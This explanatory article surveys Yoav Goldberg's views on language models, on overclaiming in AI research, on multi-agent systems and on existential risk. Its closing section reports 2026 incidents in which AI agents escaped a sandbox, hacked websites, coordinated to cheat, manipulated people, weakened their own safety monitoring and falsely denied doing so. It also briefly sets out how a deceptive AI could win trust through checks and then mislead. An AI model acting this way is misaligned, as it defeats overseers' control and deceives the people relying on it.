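# Yoav Goldberg's criticism of AI doom arguments and LLM hype

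## Goldberg's work and his 2023 account of language models

Yoav Goldberg is an Israeli computer scientist who works in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to analyse and produce human language. He comments on AI in long essays on GitHub and in short posts on X and Bluesky. He disputes inflated claims about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and disagrees just as readily with people who find those programs uninteresting. He has written much less about whether AI could endanger humanity.

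According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2017), Goldberg earned his doctorate from Ben-Gurion University in 2011 with a thesis on the syntax of modern Hebrew, spent two years at Google Research in New York, and joined Bar-Ilan University in 2013. Bar-Ilan's Gonda Multidisciplinary Brain Research Center still listed him as a professor in April 2026. CTech (2019) reported that he would lead the new Israeli branch of the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a Seattle non-profit. An older AI2 staff page gives his title as research director, but it is unclear whether he still holds the post. He wrote the textbook *Neural Network Methods for Natural Language Processing*. His papers, many of which are listed in Bar-Ilan University's *Prof. Yoav Goldberg*, include work with Omer Levy on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) and with Joakim Nivre on parsers, which work out the grammatical structure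 of a sentence.

### Shannon's guessing game

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. Goldberg (2023), in *Some remarks on Large Language Models*, explains the idea with a game that the mathematician Claude Shannon invented in 1951. An operator picks a text, cuts it at some point and hides the rest, and the players try to guess the first hidden letter in as few attempts as possible. After "the cat sat on the m", most people would guess "a" first, and they need only spelling and a familiar phrase to do so. At other cuts, players may need to use grammar, work out what a speaker means, or know how different groups of people talk.

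Modern language models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token instead of making a single guess. During training, the model receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 1 bit when p is one half and about 6.6 bits when p is one hundredth. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the average penalty over a very large body of text. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

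In talks he gave between about 2014 and 2017, Goldberg called this game "AI-complete", meaning that a program that played it at human level would have solved every other problem of AI along the way. He reasons that because the operator may cut any text anywhere, the game includes every possible conversation, every experience that people can describe in words and every question with its answer, including those in advanced mathematics and philosophy. To continue all of these as well as a person would, a player has to understand the text and the situation in it, imagine being in that situation and respond accordingly. Goldberg concludes that a program able to do that for any text would show humanlike intelligence. He concedes that the argument has a gap, since people may also need to ask about images or scenes that a text-only model cannot take in.

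The word "any" is important here because the training penalty is an average. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so a model can greatly reduce its average penalty and still fail at the few cuts where the right continuation depends on, say, a difficult proof. Perfect play may well require intelligence, but very good average play does not necessarily come close to it.

This is also why Goldberg could hold a second opinion that seems to conflict with the first. On an academic panel in the same period, someone asked what he would do with unlimited computing power. He said he would build an enormous language model, if only to prove that some problems would remain unsolved. He thought that perfect prediction would amount to intelligence, but that the networks of the day would get nowhere near it at any size. Those were recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time, and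 the newer Transformers that were replacing them.

By January 2023 he thought that forecast had been wrong, "sort of". He wrote that language models had gone through a phase shift somewhere between 60 and 175 billion parameters and become far more capable than he had thought possible for such networks. The first release of ChatGPT could do everything he had in mind when he answered on the panel. He still thought that ChatGPT had not yet solved everything, and that language modelling in Shannon's sense only partly explained its success.

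### Why ChatGPT is more than a language model

Goldberg accepts that training on text alone has a theoretical limit because it gives the model no grounding, or link between words and something outside the text. Such a model can learn how "blue" relates to other words without any connection to the colour. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* whether a system can in principle understand raw text without some form of grounding, and proved limits on what it can acquire.

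GPT-3, the large model that preceded ChatGPT, learned from existing text in books and on the internet. Goldberg argues that ChatGPT's training added partial grounding in two ways, one of which was through instructions. Annotators wrote requests such as "please summarize this text", followed by a text and its summary, and the model learned to reproduce the answers. This is usually called supervised fine-tuning, and in many later models another model writes some of the answers. Because "summarize" always appears with a summary, the word becomes tied to the task, and the model learns what users want when they ask for one.

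The other was program code. Programmers write comments in English describing what the next lines should do, so the training text pairs intentions with the code that carries them out. Goldberg also guessed that developers were training models on programs together with their outputs, which would ground the code in what it computes. He found a third addition, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the least interesting. He described it as learning from demonstrated conversations, although the term normally refers to training a model to favour those of its own answers that people score highly.

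Goldberg raises the objection that ordinary text already contains requests followed by summaries, and articles followed by abstracts, so a model like GPT-3 must have learned from them too. His reply, which he calls hand-waving, is that direct instruction teaches more efficiently. A child who hears "this is a dog" has an easier task than one who has to work out the word from overheard talk about dogs. Adding many examples of direct instruction also shifts the balance of the training data, and may reduce the amount of other text a model needs.

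The reply is plausible, but it changes the claim. If instructions in ordinary text provide some grounding, GPT-3 had some too, and ChatGPT differs in degree. The grounding is also narrow. One reader of the essay granted that a model might ground "summarise" or "translate", which name operations on text, but asked whether the same method could ever work for "floor", "chair" or "dog". Another objected that code cannot ground language because programming languages are languages too. That objection is stronger against code alone than against programs paired with their outputs, since the output depends on what the machine does when it runs the program. Goldberg answered that grounding in these models is probably partial and that he had no way to measure its extent. He added that he did not find the question very interesting, because he had never set out to build human-level AI and much is possible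 without grounding.

A Hebrew model from 2026 complicates his account of instructions. In *Dicta-LM 3.0*, Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2026) trained it on about 130 billion tokens of running text, and then on roughly 2 billion tokens of instruction conversations as the first step towards a chat model. They were not aiming for coding ability, but they included 30,000 code conversations because earlier work had found that code can improve a model's general abilities. This fits Goldberg's view of what instructions and code contribute. But his argument relied on human annotators who connect the word "summarize" to the human concept. For Dicta-LM, OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b wrote many of the answers and Dicta-LM's own base version translated most of the conversations into Hebrew, so any link to human concepts in those examples reached the new model indirectly.

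### Objections that Goldberg finds true but boring

In the essay, Goldberg goes through nine common complaints about language models. He considers them correct, or mostly correct, but beside the point, which for him is what the models can do with language.

Goldberg answers the criticism that large language models are wasteful by saying that prices fall, that developers train few such models, and that the energy involved is tiny next to the rest of human consumption. He argues that cost is an economic question and has no bearing on whether the models are interesting or useful. A reader pointed out that companies also have to run a model after training it, and that demand tends to rise as hardware becomes more efficient. Hovy (2026) notes in *Thoughts On the State of NLP* that billions of people now use NLP technologies every day, which strengthens the reader's objection.

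Goldberg agrees that language models encode biases and stereotypes, since they learn from the language of people, who stereotype constantly. He writes that anyone who applies a model to a real task needs to be careful, but that the model is no less worth studying. Models still show such biases. *Even without hate speech* (2026, in Hebrew), an article on the Israeli science site Hayadan, reports a study by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and Gal Gutman of Ben-Gurion University on biographies that language models write for invented characters. A Jewish-sounding name alone made the character more talented, powerful and ambitious, but also more distant and domineering, and less likeable. A hate speech filter would be unlikely to catch this pattern, so being careful takes more work from developers than it seems.

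Goldberg answers the objection that language models don't really understand language with "Sure. They don't. So what?" He is content with approximate understanding and would rather look at what the models manage to do. He says people who want a theory of human understanding may prefer to look elsewhere.

Goldberg answers the objection that language models only connect pieces of text according to statistics by saying it is remarkable that statistics can get a program so far. There are vastly more wrong ways than right ways to connect phrases from a large collection of text, and the models avoid most of the wrong ones. *Against LLM reductionism* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, citing evidence that models can learn general algorithms and use internal representations of the world. If so, "statistics" is a poor guide to what a model has learned, even though it fairly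 describes how developers train one.

Several readers objected that these subjects are not boring. Ten days later, Goldberg partly agreed, writing that citing sources, removing bias and saving energy all deserve research. But he said these issues concern how useful models are for particular tasks, or the ethics of deploying them, and do not show how well models handle language.

### The limits he listed, and how they have held up

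Goldberg's own list of shortcomings is "informal and incomplete" by his description. It has aged unevenly.

**Numbers and mathematics.** Goldberg thought that the models were poorly equipped for mathematics. Their tokens do not correspond to numbers in any convenient base, and the models have no consistent way of learning relations such as "greater than" or "plus one". He suspected that "they will not get very far without some more explicit modeling". Models have since got very far. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.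 The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

Goldberg was writing about how a model represents numbers internally, which a proof checker does not change. It is therefore too generous to say that a Lean proof meets the condition in his prediction, even though such a proof is about as explicit as mathematics gets. The outcome fits better with another part of his essay, where he argues that a model gains a great deal from code whose behaviour a machine can test.

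**Knowledge of knowledge.** A model predicts the next token whether it has solid information or is guessing, and Goldberg saw nothing in its training that would teach it to distinguish the two. Human demonstrations had taught ChatGPT to decline some questions, but once it started answering, it would invent details even about subjects it had just said it knew nothing about. A reader gave the example of asking for good restaurants in Drummondville, Quebec, and getting a list of places that had never existed. The same reader thought Goldberg had greatly understated the problem, because learning which sentences are well formed doesn't teach a model which are true.

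Mathematicians can work around this limit without removing it. Lean can reject a false step however confidently a model proposes it, but no such checker exists for claims about restaurants. Ordinary training choices can also make models less cautious. Shmidman and colleagues filtered out refusals when they prepared the instruction data for Dicta-LM. This probably makes the assistant more helpful, but it may also remove some examples that could teach a model to say that it does not know.

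In training, a model receives text as one long stream or as separate pieces. Goldberg argued that it therefore cannot distinguish ten news stories about a single event from stories about ten similar events. For the same reason, it has trouble with chronological order. If different texts name Obama, Trump and Biden as the current president, the model may treat all three statements as valid, because nothing indicates which text came later.

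Training in 2026 can still look much like this. Shmidman and colleagues trained Dicta-LM on their whole collection in windows of 4,096 tokens, then on part of it again in windows of about 65,000. They describe no step that links reports of the same event or orders documents by date. The longer window helps with texts that a user supplies together. It also helps to give a model today's date and fresh search results along with the question, which is now common practice. But these remedies last only for one conversation. Goldberg (2025) made a related point on Bluesky about "in-context learning", a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the user's message. He called it a very cool form of generalisation but refused to call it learning, because it is ephemeral. So the practical problem of identifying the current president has largely gone, but the gap that Goldberg described in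 training seems to remain, at least in models trained this way.

Goldberg doubted that language models could learn from rare events, recall them, or find every instance of something, because the models favour what is common and probable. He was less sure of this point than of his others. A proof that no one had written before is hardly a common continuation of existing text, so it counts against a broad version of the doubt. Recall of obscure facts is a separate question, and it appears to depend heavily on the model's size. Three versions of Dicta-LM, with 1.7, 12 and 24 billion parameters, were trained on much the same Hebrew text and scored 30.6, 54.8 and 82.7 respectively on a test of facts about Israel. The three started from different existing models, so size may not be the whole explanation. The test also doesn't measure whether a model can list every instance of something, which was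 the hardest part of Goldberg's concern.

Goldberg thought the amount of data that models need was perhaps the biggest technical problem. He was disturbed that most languages, including his native Hebrew, lack the trillions of words that developers had used for English, though he was not much troubled that people learn from far fewer words than models do. Each new language would also need its own instruction data. Translating a question into English and the answer back would work only superficially, because English text does not cover the places, customs, people and events of other societies, and even the meaning of "politeness" or "a city" varies from place to place.

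Dicta-LM is close to a direct test. Its developers, several of them at Goldberg's own university, collected about 100 billion tokens of Hebrew from web pages, social media, parliamentary transcripts, scanned books and other sources. A single English collection that they drew on holds 1.3 trillion. They did not start from nothing, but continued the training of existing models that had already learned from trillions of tokens, mostly in other languages. For the largest version, this is how the scores on Hebrew tests changed:

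| Hebrew test | Before Hebrew training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 81.2 | 86.0 |
| Pronoun puzzles (Winograd) | 80.9 | 83.8 |
| Question answering | 77.9 | 76.6 |
| Translation | 30.8 | 37.2 |
| Facts about Israel | 58.5 | 82.7 |

The starting model could already reason in Hebrew about as well as the finished one. Goldberg had not expected skill to carry over between languages so easily, though one of his readers had wondered in January 2023 whether it might. He was right that local knowledge would not carry over. The model gained that knowledge from Hebrew text, and then beat every other model on the leaderboard for facts about Israel, including one with nearly 400 billion parameters. The leaderboard's top entries are models that anyone can download, so the comparison leaves out the strongest commercial systems. Most of the Hebrew instruction data came from machine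 translation, so getting such data is less of an obstacle than Goldberg had feared.

Another line of research tries to train models without collected data. Wolman (2026), in *The Israeli breakthrough that could change the world of AI* (in Hebrew), reports that researchers at Tel Aviv and Stanford universities trained a model on material that the system generated itself, with no text, images or other information from the real world, and that it learned to make predictions in fields it had never encountered. If the method extends to language, it could reduce the amount of text that a model needs for general skills. It would not help with the part of the problem that has been hardest to solve, because a system cannot generate facts such as the street names of Haifa without real-world data.

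The last item on Goldberg's list is modularity, or how to separate a core of language and reasoning from knowledge of particular facts. He expected a solution to ease several of the other problems. Developers could give a model local knowledge without repeating all of its training, control its biases more easily, and perhaps get knowledge of knowledge "almost for free". Many researchers were already using retrieval, in which a model consults outside documents before it answers. Goldberg suspected there was a more fundamental approach, but added that his intuitions about such things had proved poor in the past. Retrieval can also return irrelevant text, and researchers at AI2's Israeli branch worked on keeping models robust when it does.

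The Dicta-LM results suggest that facts and skills can change separately to some extent within a single network. The largest version gained 24 points on Israeli facts while its reasoning scores moved by a few points, and it kept over 98 percent of its performance in English. But the 12-billion-parameter version improved by 15.5 points on pronoun puzzles as well as by 19.9 on facts, so the separation is far from complete. The models also lack what Goldberg was asking for, a component that can be taken out and replaced.

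### NLP as a limiting lens

In nearly all of the 2023 essay, Goldberg judges models by how well they understand language, the natural standard for someone in NLP. He has since come to doubt that perspective. By November 2025, the post at the top of his Bluesky page said that looking at deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) through NLP had been "expanding", but that "thinking of LLMs [large language models] with the lens of NLP is mostly limiting". He gave no reasons in the post. His other posts from 2025 suggest what he had become curious about. He asked for the best attempt to reverse-engineer Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and complained that engineers still lacked best practices for software that involves language models. These questions are about systems that act, and a theory of syntax or meaning would do little to answer them.

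Goldberg had criticized his field's priorities before. In an August 2021 tweet, he explained that NLP researchers concentrated on algorithms and leaderboards, and by then on LLMs, rather than on language itself because "it is just so much easier". Dirk Hovy, also an NLP researcher, made a similar complaint in October 2026. He argues that NLP is losing its distinct point of view because its researchers mistake higher benchmark scores for scientific progress. He wants the field to recover a perspective of its own and turn to understanding systems that serve the people who use them. Goldberg, however, doubts that the field's existing perspective is much help with LLMs.

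## Claims about AI that Goldberg says go too far

Overclaiming is saying or implying more than a result shows. A paper can overclaim without making a false statement if it has a broad title, relies on an easy test or uses a word with a grander everyday meaning. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) gives the example of "reading comprehension", which was once a grand challenge for AI but came to mean making accurate predictions on particular datasets. Researchers also overclaim when they present a guess about why a method works as an established explanation.

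Strict standards can also delay important results. The researchers behind a breakthrough in image recognition published several techniques together without testing each one separately, and some later turned out to be unnecessary. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* concedes that waiting for the extra tests might not have been worth it, because the result was so important and the experiments were so expensive.

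### The 2017 "adversarial review"

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. A generator turns random numbers into samples, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish those samples from real data. The generator uses the discriminator's output to make its samples more convincing. By 2017 GANs could produce impressive images, but text was harder because training works through many small adjustments, which can be made to a pixel's brightness but not to a word.

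Rajeswar, Subramanian and colleagues proposed a simple way around this in *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language* (2017). During training, their generator gives every word in the vocabulary a probability for each position in a sentence, instead of choosing one word. The discriminator compares these lists of probabilities with lists made from real sentences, in which the actual word has a probability of 1 and all others have 0.

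They tried the method on a toy grammar of 248 rules. Their better models produced 11-word sentences from a vocabulary of 45 words, and these obeyed the grammar more than 96 percent of the time. They also reported the best results so far on a collection of Chinese poems, although they trained on single lines of five or seven characters. Their models did much worse with ordinary English. One produced "Everyone shares that Miller seems converted President as Democrat", and another, which worked letter by letter, produced "The gry timers was faller". The researchers still described the sentences as realistic, though they admitted in the paper's abstract that adversarial methods for text lagged far behind models trained in the usual way, by predicting the next word.

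Goldberg answered with a 3,500-word post in which he told deep learning researchers to "leave language alone and stop saying you solve it", according to Synced's news article *Deep Learning Paper Sparks Online Feud!* (2017). He thought the paper's title implied that the researchers had succeeded in generating natural language, and he suggested one beginning "A Slightly Better Trick for Adversarial Training of Short Discrete Sequences". He also objected that the test grammars did not resemble natural language, and he ridiculed the sentence "what everything they take everything away from". Synced presents that sentence as a product of the grammars, but it is a sample from a model trained on English text, so it directly undermines the word "realistic".

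Goldberg was just as concerned about where the paper had appeared. The researchers, most of them at MILA, a prestigious Montreal laboratory, had posted it on arXiv, a server where researchers share papers without waiting for peer review. He accused them of "flag-planting", or claiming a topic before doing the work. He argued that because of the laboratory's reputation, everyone who later worked on the topic would have to cite the paper, and poor work would receive credit. He compared this to patent trolling, which abuses a patent system that is reasonable overall.

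Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied the next day that research communities need time to develop a common language, and that posting papers on arXiv is far more efficient than traditional publication. He had already proposed, in *A New Publishing Model in Computer Science*, that authors post papers as soon as they consider them ready and that anyone then be able to review them in public. He expected readers to ignore bad papers and later authors to cite whoever deserved the credit. But he also complained in the same pamphlet that researchers cite prominent people instead of obscure ones who had an idea first, because it is safer, which is close to Goldberg's worry about famous laboratories.

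LeCun also thought a flood of terrible papers was unlikely, because just posting a paper would do nothing for a researcher's CV. Researchers submitted 11,194 papers to arXiv in May 2017, five times as many as in May 1997 according to Synced, but the total doesn't show how many were poor. Sebastian Ruder reported in his newsletter that the main NLP conferences barred authors from posting a paper in the month before submission or while awaiting a decision on it. That rule protects anonymous reviewing but doesn't address inflated titles.

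Peer review probably would not have solved the problem Goldberg raised. Reiter (2017), in *Response to Goldberg's Blog on Deep Learning for NLG*, supported him but described similar faults in a paper at a leading peer-reviewed conference. That paper relied on a questionable automatic score and trained its network partly on the output of a hand-written program, so the network was learning to imitate existing software. Goldberg's post, by contrast, appeared within about two weeks of the paper it criticized and was much the kind of public review that LeCun had proposed.

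Later experiments supported Goldberg's complaint about evaluation. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), by Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, several of them from MILA, pointed out that researchers had often measured the quality of generated sentences but ignored their variety. By that measure, a program that repeated one good sentence forever could get a perfect score. An ordinary language model can also trade variety for quality if its temperature setting is lowered, which concentrates probability on the most likely words.

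One test used a separate network to measure how improbable each model's sentences were, so lower scores were better. The best of four GANs scored 6.91. An ordinary model scored 9.40 at a temperature of 1, but 5.50 at 0.4. When Caccia and colleagues measured quality and variety together, ordinary models also did better than the GANs. These GANs were not the ones Rajeswar and colleagues used, but Rajeswar and colleagues had also judged their Chinese poems by a score that measured only quality.

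Goldberg was therefore right about the paper. But his advice to leave language alone was bad if anyone took it literally, because deep learning researchers went on to build the models that impressed him in 2023. Xavier Amatriain, an engineering executive at Quora, took Goldberg to be saying that language is hard and outsiders should show some respect. That describes the review's tone well enough, but it is unfair to Goldberg's objections about evidence.

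### "Stochastic Parrots" and the size of models

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned about the environmental harm from training, about collections of text too large for anyone to know what they contain, and about models that repeat the prejudices in that text. In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, Goldberg (2021) agreed with most of this and urged people to read the paper, but he thought the question in its title was the wrong one.

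Goldberg argued that all these concerns apply to language models of any size. A small model trained on abusive text will repeat it. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to energy use. The Switch Transformer has more parameters than some less efficient models. Other designs reuse the same parameters in many layers, which makes the model smaller without reducing the energy needed to run it. Goldberg feared that journalists and regulators would focus on size and conclude that small models were safe.

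Gebru replied that the paper counted the amount of training data as part of a model's size. Goldberg found this an odd use of the term. Even if he accepted it, he wrote, the paper showed only that a large amount of text does not guarantee diversity or quality, not that there can be too much of it.

Goldberg had named interpretability, or how well people can understand a model's workings, as one of the underlying issues, and a reader gave a better reply on this point, arguing that size makes models harder to interpret. Linear models are among the easiest to interpret because they just add up weighted inputs, but one with a billion parameters would still be very hard to understand. If a model with only 100 parameters could write as well as GPT-3, researchers could probably work out how by brute force. Large models also need expensive hardware, which limits who can study them.

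Goldberg was right that small models can do the same harm, but he overclaimed when he said that "Size has nothing to do with it." Size affects how easily people can inspect a model, and as he acknowledged, data quality is somewhat related to the amount of data.

Goldberg also objected that Bender and colleagues presented a political opinion as if it were settled. Developers may want a model to reflect its training text as it is, or the world as they think it should be. Goldberg believed that Bender and colleagues had chosen the second aim without acknowledging the first, and that their idea of how the world should be was North American and left-leaning. He argued for keeping offensive language in a model because a filter for abusive messages has to recognise slurs, historians may want to study the prejudices of a period, and novelists write offensive dialogue. If an application should not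 produce such language, its developers can prevent that in the application itself.

Readers replied that the authors had not taken the position he was criticising. Section 6.2, the part he objected to, describes what could follow *if* a model produced abusive text and someone released it. It does not say that every model must be free of such language. The next day Goldberg added a note conceding that people could read the section as advice about risks. He wrote that anyone who read it that way probably agreed with him already. This concession does not affect his view of how models should behave, but it removes much of his case against the paper. Another reader rejected the demand that the authors label their assumptions, pointing out that nobody asks this of researchers who assume that bigger models are better.

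The most difficult objection for Goldberg, raised by several people, was that text from the web is not a natural sample of how people use language, since some groups write far more of it than others. One commenter accused him of treating the internet as a neutral picture of the world. He answered in April 2021 that he had meant only that "the data is reflective of the data." He said that text from Reddit shows how people write on Reddit, and that there are good reasons to model that.

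This position is consistent, but it justifies such a model only for people who want to study or imitate Reddit. The commenter gave the example of someone who wants reliable information about Muslims from GPT-3, which associated them with terrorism. Goldberg also conceded that current models probably do not accurately reflect even their own training text, because they favour what is common. Leaving the text unaltered therefore probably does not produce a faithful model of it.

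The commenter then asked whether Goldberg opposed selecting and documenting training data, which Bender and colleagues had recommended. Goldberg did not reply under the essay. Another reader partly agreed with Goldberg, warning that researchers who select data by hand introduce their own biases and that small datasets can leave out minorities altogether. *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (2021), a position paper that presents arguments on both sides, links the dispute to a tension between people who treat NLP as an application of deep learning and people in the more qualitative traditions of computational linguistics and AI ethics.

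Developers have since adopted something like the division Goldberg preferred. They train a model on a broad collection of text, then use supervised fine-tuning and RLHF to change how it answers, though many also filter the text before training.

### Chess without search

Strong chess programs normally search through possible moves, the replies to those moves, the replies to those, and so on. In February 2024 Google DeepMind presented a Transformer with 270 million parameters that plays without searching. The researchers trained it on about 15 billion position values from Stockfish, a leading chess engine. It reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast chess) against people on the website Lichess.

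Goldberg (2024) first reacted to the DeepMind result with "wow, crazy and interesting", but was less amazed after a closer reading. He objected mainly to commenters treating the result as evidence about how much AI systems could learn in future, or about whether neural networks can learn meaning from observation. He noted that the DeepMind researchers had claimed none of this.

The training signal is one reason for caution. Someone who learns chess by watching sees the moves and who wins. DeepMind's network was given ratings of how good positions were, which Stockfish had calculated by searching. The network does not search during a game, but it has learned from the results of an enormous number of searches. Its success shows that a network can absorb much of a searching program's judgement, but not that it could have acquired that judgement by watching people play.

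The network's input also includes only the current position, not the moves that led to it. In chess, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. Suppose a winning player has a move that would repeat a position. In one game it would be the third occurrence and let the opponent claim a draw, while in another it would be harmless. If the board looks the same in both games, the network receives the same input and has to give the same answer. More training cannot help, because the input does not show how often the position has occurred. Goldberg made the stronger claim that the rule would be very difficult to learn from observation.

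Another critic of the DeepMind paper did not find these objections severe. The critic argued that earlier moves almost never affect which move is best, so the current position is a sensible input, and that a program can play at grandmaster level without knowing the repetition rule if its opponents don't exploit the gap. The critic was more sceptical of the program's rating, because Lichess ratings tend to be higher than official ones and the people who challenge bots may not be typical players. The critic withdrew this doubt after one of the researchers replied that the program had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and lost only two of 365 games.

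The network plays about as well as DeepMind said, and its failure to account for one rule is a minor weakness. Goldberg's point still holds against people who treated the result as evidence of learning by observation, because DeepMind's researchers chose what data the network received and gave it Stockfish's answers.

### What makes a system "multi-agent"

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps, using tools such as web search and taking the results into account. By late 2024, developers were promoting "multi-agent" systems in which agents supposedly collaborated. In *What makes multi-agent LLM systems multi-agent?*, Goldberg (2024) argued that most of these systems should not be called multi-agent.

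Goldberg objects to calling simple systems "multi-agent". He describes a system that teaches people about a topic, in which a "retrieval agent" finds documents, a "relevance agent" discards the useless ones and a "summarization agent" summarises the rest. The system would work the same way if its developers called these parts tools used by a single agent. He also doesn't think a system is multi-agent just because its parts have different instructions, skills or underlying models, run at the same time, or have their outputs combined. Engineers already have names for such arrangements, including "modular" and "ensemble", and methods that go with those names. He thinks the fashionable term makes simple systems sound more powerful than they are and distracts people from what a real multi-agent system could do.

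His test is whether at least some of the agents have a private state that persists between calls and affects what they do next. This state is usually the agent's record of its conversation so far. It has to be private because an agent whose memory the others can access could just as well be part of them.

Suppose one agent writes code and another verifies it. The coder submits a program, the verifier finds faults, and the coder submits a new version. If the verifier starts afresh each time, it works like an ordinary software function that takes in code and returns comments. If it remembers its earlier comments, and perhaps the previous version and the checks it ran, it can see whether the coder has fixed the faults it found. Only the second arrangement passes the test. The two agents could even be copies of the same model, as long as they have separate histories.

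The boundary is blurry, because the coder could save the verifier's old comments and send them back with each new version, and a verifier without memory would then behave much as if it had one. Goldberg accepts that developers can reproduce persistent state in other ways, but says this adds complexity and that he would call the result multi-agent anyway. His test therefore depends on how information flows through a system, whatever its developers call the parts. Passing the test does not make a system better, since an agent's history can confuse it, and a single agent that sees the whole project may do better work than several that each see a part.

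He also describes a more demanding kind of system, in which agents work asynchronously. Each agent sends messages without waiting for answers, receives messages in the middle of a task and may ignore them, and changes an environment it shares with the other agents. He thought most developers of language model agents were neglecting this possibility.

Only some agent teams of 2025 and 2026 pass Goldberg's test. Claude Code can give a task to a subagent that starts with an empty history and returns a report. If the subagent's history ends there, this is the function call that Goldberg described. Since February 2026, Claude Code has also supported teams whose members keep their own histories and message each other as they work. Those teams pass his test and come close to the asynchronous kind he described.

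Goldberg wrote in 2024 that the term "multi-agent" suggests social behaviour that most systems at the time lacked. Agents that exchange messages while they work also come closer to that behaviour.

Goldberg had doubts about the label, but he did not dismiss agents. In a June 2025 post, he wrote that calling them "just software" is true but misses the point. He had responded similarly to people who said that language models were only statistics.

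## Goldberg on made-up answers and on existential risk from AI

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Goldberg's clearest statement about it is a short Bluesky post from October 29, 2025. The post opens with a question, in quotation marks, about whether he is afraid that a rogue AI could control the world through the AI assistants that world leaders use. He answered "well maybe", but said he was more worried about a near future in which influential people "act on random AI advice".

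He therefore accepts that an AI takeover is possible, but doesn't say how likely he thinks it is or how it might happen. He is "more worried" about bad advice, which could mean that he considers it more probable, more urgent or more harmful than a takeover. The words "near future" suggest that timing is at least part of the reason.

Four days later he asked his followers whether they had read AI 2027 and what they thought of it, but gave no opinion himself. AI 2027 is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve themselves. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) quotes a version in which an AI infects almost everyone with biological weapons and drones kill the survivors.

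Goldberg has said little publicly about existential risk beyond these posts. He does not seem to have published a longer argument about the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, or about the statement that May in which AI researchers and company heads compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Nor does he seem to have published one in 2026. It would be a mistake to assume he shares other sceptics' views. His "well maybe" is far from the position of the technology critic Paris Marx, for example, who has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI companies' products and distracts from more ordinary harms.

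In his January 2023 essay on language models, Goldberg said he was bored by the objection that nobody knows how the models will affect society. He replied that this is true of any new technology, and wrote "Let's find out", adding that people can try to be careful. He was explaining why the models deserve study, so it would be unfair to treat this as his policy on catastrophe. Such a policy would have an obvious limit, because people can't learn from a mistake they don't survive.

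### Bad advice and rogue AI

There is a good argument for Goldberg's ranking, though he did not make it in the post. To take control, a rogue AI would need aims that conflict with people's and enough ability to defeat anyone who tried to stop it. A wrong answer from a model can do serious damage if a leader fails to check it.

There is some evidence that people trust such advice too readily. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment on national security decisions with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with no experience of AI tended to be slightly wary of its recommendations, while those who knew a little relied on them too much. The effect levelled off among people who knew more. However, the participants were members of the public. A president has advisers who may catch an error, though they may have asked the same chatbot.

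The best reply to Goldberg is that a danger can be large even if another one comes first. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of AI killing everyone is 1 percent. The expected loss is then about 80 million lives, roughly as many people as died in the Second World War. Someone could agree with Goldberg about which danger will come first and still think governments should spend more on preventing the later one.

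The two dangers can also come from the same reliance on AI. A leader who follows a faulty model without checking its advice would probably follow a hostile one too. In the catastrophic ending of AI 2027, senior officials come to depend on an AI's advice before it turns on humanity. This partly supports Goldberg, because teaching leaders to check AI advice now could also make a later takeover harder.

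But checking works much better against random errors than against deliberate deception. If a model is wrong at random one time in ten, an office that checks a sample of its answers will soon notice. An AI that misled people deliberately could give excellent advice for years, so that the checks made people trust it more, and then deceive them on the one decision that mattered.

### What AI agents did in 2026

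Rogue AI was still mostly hypothetical when Goldberg wrote his post, but in 2026 AI agents repeatedly acted outside their instructions. Yudkowsky, So8res (Nate Soares) and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recount that agents began breaking loose within OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. The agents also coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. In a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their 2025 book of the same name that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they have a strong view about what these events mean.

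Fortune (2026) also reported the central incident in their account, saying that OpenAI's agents had escaped a sandbox, a restricted environment for testing software, and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The magazine pointed out that people would consider some of this conduct a crime if a human were involved.

Other cases concerned the controls themselves. In October, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this could be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The same month, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended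 actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These incidents show that an AI can cause harm without a person first deciding to act on its advice, a possibility that Goldberg's comparison leaves out. They also weaken the idea that rogue AI is far off, although the agents were far less capable than the one in the question he was answering. They don't prove that a model aims to control the world, because an agent that will do anything to finish a task can break into a website without any larger goal.

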